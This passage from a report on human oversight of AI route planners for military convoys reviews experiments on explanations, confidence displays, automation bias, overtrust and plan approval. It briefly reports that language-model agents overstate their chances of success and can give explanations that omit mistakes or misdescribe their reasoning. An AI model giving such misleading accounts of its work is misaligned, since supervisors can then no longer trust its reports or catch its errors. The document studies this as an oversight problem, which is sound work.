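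Letting the students choose when to see detail did not improve their decisions compared with either fixed display. They may have misjudged when they needed help, but the experiment can't show this. They tended to ask for detail on harder missions, where they would probably have made more mistakes anyway, so comparing their results with and without it would be misleading.

The fixed displays also had weaker effects than the researchers expected. In the first experiment, students accepted 92% of right suggestions with the detailed display and 88% with the basic one, but they were no better overall at telling right suggestions from wrong. They were also more inclined to accept suggestions with the detailed display. Their bias (c), which is negative when people tend to agree, was −0.48 with the detailed display and −0.30 with the basic one. In the second experiment, the detailed display clearly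 helped only students who used it in the last of three blocks of missions. Students seem to need practice before they can use the extra information well.

Because these results differed from their earlier ones, Tatasciore and colleagues pooled all six of their experiments that compared basic and detailed displays. On average, people with detailed displays accepted more correct suggestions, decided faster, and reported less workload and more trust. They were also better at telling correct suggestions from wrong ones, but their rate of rejecting wrong ones did not reliably improve. Pooling the experiments gives a more precise average, and the researchers included their disappointing results. But the same group ran all six experiments with similar tasks, so the average may not apply to experienced supervisors or to route planning.

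This pattern would still be useful in the convoy example. Raising the acceptance of right suggestions from 88% to 92% would avoid four more threats in every 100, saving 720 minutes. The pattern would be less useful where accepting a wrong suggestion is the more serious error, such as when a suggested detour crosses a bridge that can't carry the vehicles.

### Why reasons may not expose errors

The first RoboLeader experiment and the vehicle experiments gave different results for wrong suggestions, possibly because participants had to find errors in different ways. RoboLeader's reason named one hazard, and a message from command could show that the hazard had gone. The Recommender's mistake could be in any of several numbers, so participants had to compare each one with the map, which takes much more effort than confirming a plan that looks sensible.

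The detailed display in the vehicle task also promoted the Recommender's choice. For each factor, it labelled one vehicle "better" and outlined its score in green, even when it had mistakenly marked the wrong vehicle. A participant in a hurry could count the green outlines and agree. The researchers didn't record where participants looked, so they can't tell whether people ignored the reasons for wrong suggestions or read them and missed the mistake. Both research groups recommend finding out by tracking eye movements or by hiding the information until participants uncover it.

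### What to put on the display

Designers should start with the facts most likely to show that a suggestion is wrong. For a route planner, these include the hazard that prompted the detour, the source of the report and anything relevant that the planner left out. In the vehicle task, an omitted condition appeared only as a missing symbol, which is easy to overlook. A fixed list of factors, each marked as used or not used, would make omissions visible. In the US Air Force's example of an infrared-guided weapon, the operator would have known what to check from a line reading "cloud: not considered".

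The display should also let the supervisor compare the two routes on the same criteria. The next table shows an invented display for the convoy in the worked example.

| | Main road | Eastern road (suggested) |
|---|---|---|
| Reported threat | Possible roadside bomb | None |
| Latest report used | Patrol, 13:10 | Drone, 13:35 |
| Unchecked road | None | Last 3 km |
| Bridge limits | Suitable for all vehicles | Suitable for all vehicles |
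| Weather | Not considered | Not considered |
| Expected arrival | 15:00 | 15:20 |

A side-by-side display lets a supervisor who has heard that engineers removed the bomb at 13:30 see that the planner's latest report predates the removal. A supervisor who knows that heavy rain has flooded the eastern road can see that the planner didn't consider the weather. Otherwise, the supervisor would have to gather these facts from the map and the messages while watching the cameras.

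The second RoboLeader experiment suggests that such a comparison can lead people to reject good detours. A supervisor may see the unchecked 3 km and stay on the main road, even though the bomb there is the greater danger. Adding the acceptance threshold to the display could help. For instance, the display could state that the commander wants the convoy to take the detour unless the bomb is very unlikely. Neither RoboLeader experiment tested such a display, so designers would need to try it and count both wrong acceptances and wrong rejections.

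Designers should leave out any detail that supervisors don't know how to use, or explain what to do about it. In the invented test, the planner's suggestions in towns were right 80% of the time with fresh threat reports and 40% with reports over four hours old. Showing only "4 hours" leaves the supervisor to guess how much the age matters. A better message would be "This threat report is old. Ask for a new one if the convoy can keep moving, otherwise take the detour." The detour is still worth accepting because its 40% chance of being right is above the 10% threshold in the worked convoy example.

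The most important facts should appear without a click, because participants in the vehicle experiments left the detailed display closed on more than half their missions. Longer explanations can stay behind a button for supervisors who have time to read them.

The display must also show the reasons the planner actually used. In the vehicle experiments, the detailed display reproduced the Recommender's mistakes, so a careful participant could find them. A planner built on a language model can write a plausible explanation that leaves out a mistake or doesn't match how it chose the route. Designers can avoid part of this problem by taking the list of reports and their times directly from the planner's input records, instead of asking the model to describe them. These records show what information the planner received, but not how much weight it gave each report.

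## Showing the supervisor how sure the planner is

A supervisor needs more than a list of the reports behind a suggestion to judge how likely it is to be right. A display can show how uncertain the situation is, how confident the planner is in this suggestion, or how often the planner has been right in similar conditions. All three can appear as percentages, but they help the supervisor in different ways.

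Uncertainty about the world concerns the planner's inputs. A message such as "fog may slow vehicles on the eastern road" gives the supervisor something specific to ask about. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, note that such messages can help people accept correct advice when the display also shows the planner's reasons. But the messages don't show how much the uncertainty affects the choice of route. If the eastern road is better with or without fog, the planner can be unsure about the fog and still sure that the eastern road is the better choice.

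Confidence is the planner's estimate, based on all its inputs, of the probability that its suggestion is right. A busy supervisor can use it to pick out the suggestions that most need checking, but it doesn't show what may be wrong with them.

Testing measures the planner's past reliability independently of the confidence it reports. A supervisor who knows that the planner was right in only four of ten tests in towns with old reports can doubt a reported confidence of 90% there. But information about a system's record can raise trust without making people more discerning. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, people who knew the bias of a target-recognition aid trusted it more than people who didn't. Their trust did not differ significantly between a version with few false alarms and one with many.

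### Pilots with an icing aid

McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested a continuously updated display of an aid's confidence with 30 instructor pilots. Each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator, with an aid that helped detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half the pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half saw its current confidence.

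The pilots who saw the aid's updated confidence had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were more likely to reverse their first response when it didn't work, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. According to Tatasciore and colleagues, they were also less prone to automation bias, meaning over-reliance on the aid's advice.

However, many of these pilots reported rejecting all low-confidence advice. The aid was right on 89% of high-confidence trials and 25% of low-confidence ones, so this strategy was right on three out of four low-confidence trials, but it also meant rejecting the low-confidence advice that was correct.

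In the convoy example, the same habit would be a serious mistake, because a 25% chance of being right is still well above the 10% acceptance threshold. A supervisor who sees only the label "low confidence" can't tell that the suggestion meets the threshold.

### Students with a vehicle recommender

The 2024 experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues used a smaller difference in confidence. In the vehicle task described earlier, 131 students each completed 100 missions with a basic display and 100 with a detailed display that showed the Recommender's calculations. The Recommender was right 75% of the time. Students had up to 25 seconds per decision and learned after each mission whether they and the Recommender had been right.

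For 67 of the students, the display also marked each suggestion "highly confident" or "somewhat confident". They learned in training that these meant 90% and 60% confidence. The labels were accurate. In every 100 missions, 45 of the 50 highly confident suggestions were right, as were 30 of the 50 somewhat confident ones.

| | Basic display | Detailed display | Basic display with confidence | Detailed display with confidence |
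|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 85% | 91% | 87% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 72% | 73% | 72% | 73% |
| Correct decisions (calculated) | 82% | 87% | 83% | 87% |
| Time for a correct decision | 11.9 s | 10.7 s | 11.4 s | 10.7 s |
| Trust rating, from 1 to 5 | 2.29 | 2.58 | 2.52 | 2.62 |

(The paper's summary table appears to list the acceptance rates for the two displays the wrong way round. The figures above come from its breakdown by group, which agrees with its statistical tests.)

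The share of correct decisions is the average of the two rates, weighted by how often the advice was right or wrong. Without confidence information, this gives 0.75 × 0.85 + 0.25 × 0.72, or about 82%, for the basic display and about 87% for the detailed one. Accepting everything would have given 75%. The same students had scored 84% in practice missions without advice, so the Recommender with the basic display did not improve their decisions. With the detailed display, they scored about three points higher than in practice. Even that gain may overstate the Recommender's benefit, because practice was only 20 missions and students would probably have improved with experience.

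Showing the students the planner's confidence had no significant overall effect on accuracy, decision time, workload or trust, but they did use the information. They accepted 87% of right suggestions at lower confidence and 91% at higher confidence. They rejected 74% of wrong suggestions at lower confidence but only 64% at higher confidence. They also took longer over lower-confidence suggestions, 12.0 seconds compared with 10.3. These differences roughly cancelled out because the two confidence labels appeared equally often.

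The researchers had expected students to check the detailed display for mistakes when a suggestion came with low confidence. If they did, it helped little, since students rejected 75% of the wrong, lower-confidence suggestions with the detailed display and 74% with the basic one.

### Why an honest label may not improve judgement

A label of 60% means that four in ten such suggestions are wrong, but the supervisor can't use the label to tell which ones. The label therefore works like a change in the base rate. It gives the supervisor a reason to demand more or less evidence before accepting a suggestion, which shifts bias (c) but does not change sensitivity (d′) within each label. In the experiment, sensitivity was 1.87 at lower confidence and 1.80 at higher confidence, which was not a significant difference.

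Signal detection theory also gives the bias that produces the most correct decisions. If p is the probability that a suggestion is right and both kinds of error are equally bad, the formula is:

best c = ln[(1 − p) / p] / d′

At 60% confidence, the students' bias was −0.23, close to the best value of about −0.22. At 90%, the best value was about −1.2, but their bias was only −0.53, so they were too suspicious of these suggestions. As a result, they made correct decisions on about 88% of them, when accepting every one would have given 90%. These are rough estimates because each student saw only ten wrong suggestions labeled 90%, and the formula assumes that the evidence follows a normal distribution.

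Under the same model, even perfect use of the labels would have produced a gain of less than two percentage points for someone with the students' sensitivity. An experiment of this size could easily miss an improvement that small.

Showing the supervisor how sure the planner is may not help when one kind of error is much worse than the other. In the convoy example, labels of 60% and 90% are both far above the threshold, so the supervisor would make the same decision with either label unless they can check the suggestion.

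### Using low confidence to direct checks

Confidence is more useful when the supervisor can check only some suggestions. Suppose a supervisor receives 100 suggestions with the labels from the 2024 experiment, has time to check 50, and accepts the rest. Suppose also that a check always reveals whether a suggestion is right.

| Strategy | Correct decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Accept everything | 75 |
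| What the students with confidence labels achieved | 85 |
| Check 50 at random and accept the rest | 87.5 |
| Check the 50 less confident suggestions and accept the rest | 95 |

With the same number of checks, the labels prevent seven or eight more errors, but only because checking reveals them. If the supervisor instead reworked the 50 lower-confidence suggestions by hand, at the 82% accuracy these students had in practice, the total correct would be 86, hardly better than the students' actual result.

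Errors may have been harder to find in the experiment than they are in the field. The researchers assigned the confidence labels to missions at random, so a mistake with a low-confidence label was no easier to see than any other. A real planner may have low confidence because a report is old or a sensor is blocked, and the display can show that cause so that the supervisor knows what to check as well as when to check it.

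The students also had only one task. Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that confidence information may matter more when other work competes for attention, as it did in the studies where graded alarms helped.

In the convoy example, the planner's stated confidence determines how long a check is worth waiting for. At 60%, a perfect check is worth a wait of up to 8 minutes, because it saves a 20-minute detour four times in ten. At 90%, the limit falls to 2 minutes. A useful message might therefore read: "Confidence is 60%. The threat report is five hours old. Wait up to 8 minutes for a reliable check; otherwise, take the detour."

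Designers could show such a message only when a check is worthwhile. Warmsley et al. (2025) describe a shift in research from constantly showing confidence or reliability to showing it selectively. Supervisors may then take the absence of a message as proof that a suggestion is sound, the same problem that arises when people rely on an alert system's silence.

### Confidence stated by language models

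Showing the supervisor the planner's confidence doesn't work if that confidence is wrong, and language models' confidence estimates have often been far too high. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had agents built on three models attempt 100 programming tasks. A second agent built on the same model then inspected each finished solution and estimated the probability that it was correct.

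| Model | Average stated chance of success | Actual success rate | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

A discrimination score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The two labels in the 2024 vehicle experiment would score 0.70. Estimates made before the work began tended to discriminate slightly better than those made afterwards, but the difference was not significant. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution distracted the reviewing agent from the task's difficulty. Newer models may be better calibrated, as Rabanser and colleagues found on other tasks.

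Telling the reviewing agent to search for faults brought its estimates closer to the truth. With GPT-5.2-Codex, confidence fell by almost the same amount for successes (0.11) and failures (0.12), so the agent was no better at telling them apart. A standard statistical correction of the original estimates gave much better calibration. With the other two models, there is weak evidence that confidence fell more for failures, which would make it easier to tell them from successes. Testers of a route planner should check whether confidence falls more for failures than for successes before concluding that a new prompt improves the agent's judgement.

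Updating the confidence estimate during the work, as the icing aid did during flight, did not solve the problem. Confidence fell as the work progressed in 71% of GPT-5.2-Codex's attempts and 97% of Claude Opus 4.5's, to a similar extent whether or not the attempt later succeeded. A supervisor watching such a display would see confidence fall on both good and bad routes.

Training can make an agent's stated confidence more accurate. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, rewarded a small language-model agent for stating confidence that matched the outcome of its task. In a text-based simulation of household tasks, its average calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. The trained agent could recognise tasks it was likely to fail from its first step, but it was less able to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. For a route planner, the first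 ability would mostly repeat what reliability by condition already shows, such as that old reports in towns lead to mistakes. The supervisor also needs to know whether a particular detour is a mistake.

### Words, numbers and maps

*U-Lens* (2026) sorts displays of uncertainty into numerical, graphical and verbal forms. Words are quick to read but vague unless someone defines them, which is why the vehicle experiment taught students what its two labels meant. People can disagree about what a percentage measures, even though it looks precise. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight chatbot users about labels and percentages. Some took 85% confidence to mean the probability that the answer was right. Others took it to mean the share of the answer that was right or that came from its source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already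 checked the answer. A route display should therefore show "85% likely that this detour avoids a real threat" instead of "85% confidence".

The format used to show the planner's confidence may matter less than defining what that format means. In an experiment by Bartlett and McCarley, cited by Tatasciore and colleagues, people used an automated aid to judge whether an image contained more blue or orange dots. Stating the aid's certainty as a percentage or as odds did not improve how they used its advice. Warren and colleagues compared confidence labels, percentages, sources and other indicators in an experiment with 5,151 people. The indicators had small effects on how people first judged an answer, and these effects disappeared once people learned whether the answer was correct.

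Language models also often express certainty in their wording. Earlier research cited in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that English-language models are less accurate when they use expressions of certainty. A planner's written explanation could therefore sound sure even when the number beside it is low. Designers can avoid this by using fixed wording for each range of tested confidence.

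More detail about confidence doesn't necessarily make people more careful. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with a language model's answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. The other three groups saw it for the whole answer, for each reasoning step, or as shading on individual words. People who saw shaded words agreed with the model 73% of the time, compared with 67% for those who saw no uncertainty information. People who saw uncertainty for each step followed fewer links and made fewer web searches. Accuracy was between 62% and 66% in all four groups, with no significant differences.

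The displays also differed in their graphics and in how the researchers obtained the uncertainty, so the level of detail alone may not explain the results. The results still give designers a reason to count outside checks when testing a display, because a supervisor who studies a detailed breakdown of the planner's uncertainty may feel no need to call the patrol.

A map that shades each segment by its risk can hide the risk of the whole route. Four unwatched segments can each look pale even though their combined risk is the 19% calculated earlier. The display should show the total risk for each route as well as shading the segments. *Effects of Probabilistic Risk Situation Awareness Tool (RSAT)* describes an experiment with combined weather risks for simulated flight paths. The researchers varied the accuracy of the probabilities and measured sensitivity, bias and trust, which is a good model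 for testing a route display.

*The Impact of Uncertainty Visualization on Trust in Thematic Maps* (2026) reports that evidence on how uncertainty affects trust in maps is scarce, and the studies it reviews concern hazards and forecasts, not routes. In one, uncertainty on hazard maps influenced where people chose to live, and risk-prone people interpreted it differently from cautious ones. In another, people's trust in COVID-19 forecast maps rose as the maps showed more forecasts, then levelled off and fell as the maps became more complex. A convoy map may therefore work better with a few clear categories than with fine shading. It should at least mark roads that a patrol has found clear differently from roads that nobody has checked.

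## Arranging the work so that suggestions are examined

Supervisors can accept a suggestion without reading the facts on the display, even when the display shows the right ones. Whether they examine the suggestion also depends on how the work is arranged, including what they do before they see it, how many other tasks they have and what happens if they don't answer.

### Automation bias, complacency and rejection after errors

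Automation bias is the tendency to let a machine's advice replace one's own search for information. A supervisor with this bias may accept a detour without reading a message saying that engineers have cleared the road, or miss an ambush because the planner didn't flag it. Complacency is a related lapse in which people stop monitoring a system that usually works. It appears mostly when other tasks compete for attention. In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, people who had two other tasks missed many failures of an automated engine monitor, while people who only had to watch the monitor caught far more.

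People who supervise AI agents also take shortcuts. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites studies in which users took fluent writing or citations as signs of accuracy. Experienced software developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, and assumed code was correct if it passed its tests.

Supervisors can also make the opposite mistake and reject good advice after seeing the system make an error. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) cites studies in which people lost trust in an AI system once they noticed an error, and sometimes stopped using it. It also cites evidence that people are more willing to work with an imperfect system if they can change its output. If an arrangement only makes suggestions harder to accept, supervisors may therefore go from accepting bad ones to rejecting good ones.

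### Airline pilots and a poor reroute

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, tested 30 airline pilots who averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying. Each pilot used one of three versions of a planning tool to decide what an aircraft should do in four situations. In the first, pilots drew their own routes and the computer calculated fuel and arrival times. In the second, they could also ask the computer for a route within limits they set on turbulence and rain. The third did all this and also proposed a route automatically at the start.

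In the third situation, thunderstorms lay across the route from Cheyenne to San Antonio. The computer treated the weather forecast as certain, so under its strictest limits it proposed an eastern route between two severe storms that could grow and merge. A western route was safer.

| Pilots, out of 10 per version | Drew their own routes | Could ask for a route | Received a route automatically |
|---|---|---|---|
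| Chose the poor eastern route | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Worked out more than one kind of route in detail | 5 | 3 | 9 |

Nine of the ten pilots who received a route automatically still worked out alternatives. Several of them produced the western route but rejected it solely because moderate turbulence was forecast for the last third of the flight. They then chose the computer's route without examining its risks as closely. One said afterwards that he preferred the western route to the one he had chosen.

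In *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a report on the same experiment, Smith, McCoy and colleagues write that one design caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor change. But the difference was only three pilots, and chance could easily explain it (p ≈ 0.30 by Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts). The records of what the pilots looked at and said are better evidence of how a suggestion can mislead someone who is trying to check it.

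Taking the suggestions away also led some pilots to choose worse routes. In the second situation, tailwinds made a northern route faster. Four of the ten pilots who drew their own routes went south, which used about 3% more fuel and took about eight minutes longer. Three of the pilots in that group had not looked at the wind map. All ten pilots who received a suggestion went north. In the thunderstorm case, one pilot who drew his own route flew around the whole storm and used 24% more fuel than the western route needed. Another chose the poor eastern route without the computer suggesting it.

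### People who followed a faulty robot

Time pressure and danger can make people follow a machine they have just seen fail. *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016) describes an experiment in which a robot guided each of 26 participants to a room, performing poorly on the way for half of them. When a fire alarm then sounded and artificial smoke filled the hallway, all 26 followed the robot's directions.

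Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) reports that the research used 42 volunteers, most of them college students. A hidden researcher controlled the robot. In some trials, it entered the wrong room and circled twice before reaching the right one. During the alarm, it pointed to an exit at the back of the building, while the doorway participants had entered through was marked with exit signs. In smaller follow-up trials, the robot also made obvious errors during the emergency. Even when it pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, most people did not leave the way they had come in.

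Only about 13 people in the main experiment had seen the robot perform poorly. Even if all 13 followed it, the true refusal rate could be as high as 21%, by the same 95% limit that testers use for error-free trials. The volunteers may also have assumed that a university would not put them in real danger.

The researchers suggest that the pressure of an emergency made the robot an authority figure. In their earlier simulations, which had no realistic emergency, people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. *The Development of Overtrust* suggests that physical danger may explain the difference, perhaps because frightened people shift responsibility to the robot. But the experiments also differed in other ways, and *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022) describes the effects of people's attitudes to automation, the type of emergency and the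 robot's human-like features as still speculative.

A calm exercise may therefore give the wrong idea of which error to expect from a convoy supervisor. A supervisor who rejects too many suggestions in the simulator after seeing the planner make a mistake could still accept too many under fire.

### Approving plans written by language models

He and colleagues tested whether people judge a language model's plan better when they take part in the work. An agent handled six everyday tasks in a simulation, such as paying a credit card bill and planning a trip. It wrote a step-by-step plan and then carried out each step. The researchers divided the 248 participants into four groups. One group watched the agent plan and act on its own, one could edit the plan, one could approve or correct each action, and one could do both.

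The agent ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from early 2023 several generations behind those in use in 2026, so its success rates are out of date. People's reactions to a plausible plan may have changed less, but an experiment with a current model would have to confirm that.

Editing the plans did not make participants better at judging them. Participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome, and the researchers counted trust as calibrated if someone trusted a fully correct plan or distrusted a flawed one. Between 75% and 97% of each group met this standard on the three tasks with correct original plans, but only 3% to 27% did on the three with flawed plans. The four groups averaged 50% or 51%, about what someone would score by trusting all six original plans.

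The measure somewhat overstates how gullible people were. The original plan for the credit card task had a flaw, but the agent still reached the correct result 78% of the time when it worked alone. The researchers therefore counted people as wrong for trusting that plan to produce a correct outcome, even though it usually did.

Editing slightly raised the average quality of a bad currency-exchange plan, from 2.0 to about 2.35 on a five-point scale, but lowered the average quality of the three correct plans from 5.0 to between 4.3 and 4.8. Taking part in planning also increased mental demand and frustration.

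Correcting individual actions helped most in the trip-planning task. The agent's plan was correct, but in carrying it out, the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. It succeeded 6% of the time on its own and 23% when participants could correct its actions. Across all six tasks, though, involving people made no significant difference to accuracy. The trip task shows why a plan is a poor guide to what an agent will do, and why a supervisor who approves "avoid the flooded bridge" still needs to see which road the planner picks.

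Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, ran a preliminary study with 30 people and GPT-4o. Participants judged plans for a robot that moved balls between rooms. A conventional planner was always right, while the language model's plans were right half the time. People judged 76% of the language model's plans correctly when they saw only the plan, and 88% when they also saw an explanation (p = 0.020).

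However, the explanation that participants saw before deciding stated whether the plan was right and, if not, which step was wrong. The study therefore shows that people benefit from a reliable error report, but not that they benefit from a planner's own account of its reasons, which may repeat the mistake in the plan.

In another version, participants chose the step from which the model would rewrite the plan. They judged 69% of plans correctly, and their trust averaged 4.45 out of 7, compared with 3.85 for the basic version. Neither difference was statistically significant. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may assume a revised plan has been corrected, although the same model has only tried again. The evidence for this effect is still weak, but testers of route planners should look for it.

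In *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026) had 24 people build spreadsheets with an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, with and without agreeing on a plan first. The finished spreadsheets were of similar quality, but people made fewer later corrections and liked the tool more when they had agreed on a plan.

The planning version in the spreadsheet study first asked clarifying questions, and if the user skipped one, it stated its assumption in the plan. Users could also run the plan up to a chosen step and inspect the result before continuing. A route planner could, for example, ask whether concealment matters more than delay, or plan only as far as the next safe junction. The study did not test whether either feature helps people catch a seeded error.

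### Forming a view before seeing the suggestion

One way to make supervisors examine a suggestion is to have them assess the situation first. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) provides indirect support. The researchers recorded 77 people who worked on three tasks with a chatbot that gave some plausible false information. Those who adopted little of it tended to read the task carefully at the start and to work more independently once they had verified the chatbot's answer. Those who adopted more kept going back to the answer, and some accepted it even after having doubts and asking further questions. Careful people may be more likely both to read the task closely and to reject false information, so the study can't show that making someone read first would protect them.

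Better evidence comes from a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues on cognitive forcing functions, which are design features that make people think before proceeding. One design required people to make their own decision before seeing the AI's recommendation. The forcing functions reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary explanations.

People who form a view first can also become too attached to it. This may have happened in the camouflaged-soldier studies, where most participants favored their own answers over those of a more accurate detector. The pilots who drew their own routes also used more fuel and time.

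The planner could show a convoy supervisor the threat report at once, with the question "Is the main road still usable?", and display its detour after the supervisor answers. The supervisor doesn't need to plan a whole route, so this takes a few seconds, and the answer records what the supervisor thought before seeing the advice. The question should not delay an urgent warning, so when the junction is close, the planner should show the threat and the detour together.

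### Offering several routes

Layton and colleagues recommend that the computer work out the best route of each kind, such as one north of a storm and one south of it, and leave the choice to the pilot. They expect that having to choose will make pilots look at the data. It would also spare pilots the search for routes, which they found hard when they drew their own. The researchers did not test the idea, and they warn that people may fixate on the options they see and miss a better one.

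The options should differ substantially, such as an eastern road, a western road and a delay at the last safe junction. Two detours over the same bridge give the supervisor little to compare. Marking one option as the best can still lead the supervisor to accept it without examining it. Participants in the uncrewed-vehicle experiments saw two plans and still accepted many wrong recommendations.

All the options may also share the same flaw. In the thunderstorm case, a planner that treated forecasts as certain would have done so for every route it proposed. Showing several routes helps supervisors see trade-offs, but they need information from outside the planner to find a shared error.

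### Asking for a reason

A supervisor who has to explain a decision may notice that there is no good reason for it. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested questions meant to prompt this kind of scrutiny on 214 people reviewing AI plans for writing tasks. One group had to identify the plan's assumptions, another had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both, and a fourth was given no questions.

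Asking about assumptions reduced over-reliance the most and did not increase mental load. Adding the what-if question brought no further benefit and may have been counterproductive. Users thought the what-if question was more helpful, so a designer who relied on their opinions would have chosen the less effective question. Similarly, Buçinca and colleagues found that people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most.

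Unlike the writers in this experiment, a convoy supervisor has to answer while steering vehicles, and so needs a question that takes only seconds, such as "Which report does this detour depend on, and is it still true?" A free-text box makes it easy to type "agreed" and move on.

Requiring a reason only for acceptance would make rejection the easier choice. In the worked convoy example, a wrong rejection does nine times as much harm as a wrong acceptance, so this could easily do more harm than it prevented. The supervisor should answer the same question whichever way they decide.

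Answering the question also takes time. Under setting A, the planner raises 92.5 alerts per 1,000 segments. If the convoy had to halt for one minute at each alert, the question would need to prevent about five needless detours per 1,000 segments to make up for the delay. If the convoy can keep moving while the supervisor answers, the question mainly takes up the supervisor's attention.

### Checks triggered by risk

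Supervisors who must answer a question about every suggestion soon answer it out of habit. The alternative is to require a check only when a suggestion is more likely than usual to be wrong or its result would be hard to reverse.

In the invented test of 200 suggestions, the planner made 28 errors, but only six were among the 120 suggestions for open roads with fresh reports. If supervisors could check 80 suggestions, a random selection would include about 11 errors, while the 80 that involved towns or old reports would include 22.

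Supervisors should not have to decide when to look more closely, since students in the vehicle experiments were little more likely to open the detailed display when the risk was higher. The planner can prompt supervisors automatically, using triggers that staff set before departure. Useful triggers for a convoy include an old threat report, an unchecked stretch of road and a detour where heavy vehicles can't turn around.

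The check still has to be worth the wait, so the rule should not require a patrol's report after a red alert, because the report could not change the decision at that point.

Supervisors may take the absence of a trigger as a sign of safety, as they may with a silent alert system, and would then miss the six errors on open roads. Requiring supervisors to check a small random share of the remaining suggestions would catch some of these errors and keep them in practice.

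### Limiting the workload

None of these arrangements works if the supervisor has no time for them. In the eye-tracking experiment, busy pilots with unreliable aids missed about half of the system failures. Workload limits should therefore be based on how long a proper review takes, and the number of vehicles per supervisor should be set to fit those limits.

Suppose each convoy covers 30 segments an hour, a proper review takes four minutes, and the supervisor can spend 20 minutes an hour on reviews. That allows five reviews an hour.

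| | Alerts per convoy per hour | Convoys one supervisor can handle |
|---|---|---|
| Setting A | 2.8 | 1 |
| Setting B | 1.3 | 3 |

The alert threshold also affects how many supervisors a mission needs. Setting A loses less time to errors if supervisors follow its alerts, but with these figures it requires three supervisors for three convoys.

Averages also don't show when alerts overlap. If alerts under setting A arrived at random, the next one would have a 17% chance of arriving within the four minutes needed to review the last. Real alerts would overlap more often, because one attack or storm can affect several roads at once. The staff therefore need to decide in advance who takes over when a second suggestion arrives, or which vehicles slow down to gain time.

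Keeping each supervisor's workload low is expensive because it requires more people. A supervisor with too little to do may also stop paying attention, so the lowest possible workload is not the best one.

### Consent, veto and what happens when time runs out

Even with a sensible workload, a supervisor will sometimes miss the deadline for responding to a suggestion. The convoy then stays on its old route under a consent rule, but takes the detour under a veto rule.

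A consent rule, which keeps the old route until the supervisor approves a change, can lead a convoy into danger even though leaving the route unchanged can look cautious. Suppose the planner reports that floodwater is undermining a bridge four minutes ahead, and the last junction before it is one minute away. The supervisor is on the radio about a casualty and doesn't see the message, so the convoy passes the junction and drives on towards the bridge.

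The acceptance threshold can also settle the default. If a suggestion is worth accepting on the evidence available when time runs out, the convoy should follow it. Suppose supervisors miss 10% of the alerts under setting A on the worked convoy's route. Over 1,000 segments, the losses from the missed alerts would be:

- Consent, with the old route as the default: 4.5 real threats × 180 = 810 minutes
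- Veto, with the detour as the default: 4.75 needless detours × 20 = 95 minutes

The answer changes if the detour is hard to reverse. For the narrow track where heavy vehicles can't turn, the threshold for taking the detour was a 25% chance of a real threat. An amber alert means a 21% chance, so the convoy should stay on the old route if nobody responds.

A veto also gives the supervisor less reason to examine a suggestion, because doing nothing is enough to accept it. Under a veto, an enemy who can plant a false report and jam the supervisor's radio could steer the convoy onto a road the enemy has chosen. A consent rule prevents this, but jamming would then stop the convoy from avoiding real threats.

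Sometimes a third default is better than either route. The convoy could slow down before the junction or wait at a safe place, which keeps both routes available. This fails if the convoy is exposed while it waits or if vehicles behind it can't stop.

Before the mission, the staff should decide what happens if each kind of suggestion goes unanswered. The display should show this default with the time limit, for example, "Convoy turns east if no answer by 13:42." If the supervisor doesn't respond to the first message, the planner can alert a second person before the time limit. The log should record unanswered suggestions separately from accepted and rejected ones, because they don't show how the supervisor judged them.

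These recommendations rest on calculation more than on experiments, since silence had no such consequences in the RoboLeader simulation, which paused for each decision.

### The dispute over fast military recommendations

A public argument in 2026 about human review of military AI concerns targeting in the US operation against Iran, where wrongly accepting a suggestion can mean striking the wrong people. The losses and legal issues in targeting differ greatly from those in rerouting a convoy.

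In The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026), Lieutenant Colonel Patricia Brennan of the US Air Force argues that analysts must know when to question an AI's recommendations. Brennan also cites Admiral Brad Cooper, who said AI had helped cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. Lieutenant General Michael Conley said threat information now reached cockpits in two or three seconds instead of 20 or 30 minutes, which made crews safer.

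Critics of AI military targeting doubt that a person's approval guarantees control when the system works so quickly. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses made this case to Congress in September, arguing that AI leaves people less time to intervene as it takes on more of the work of identifying targets.

Both sides see a need for human judgement. The commanders' figures measure how fast information moves. Faster warnings could give a supervisor more time to check recommendations, but neither the speed figures nor the existence of an approval step shows whether people use that time to catch bad ones.

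### Legal duties and aviation guidance

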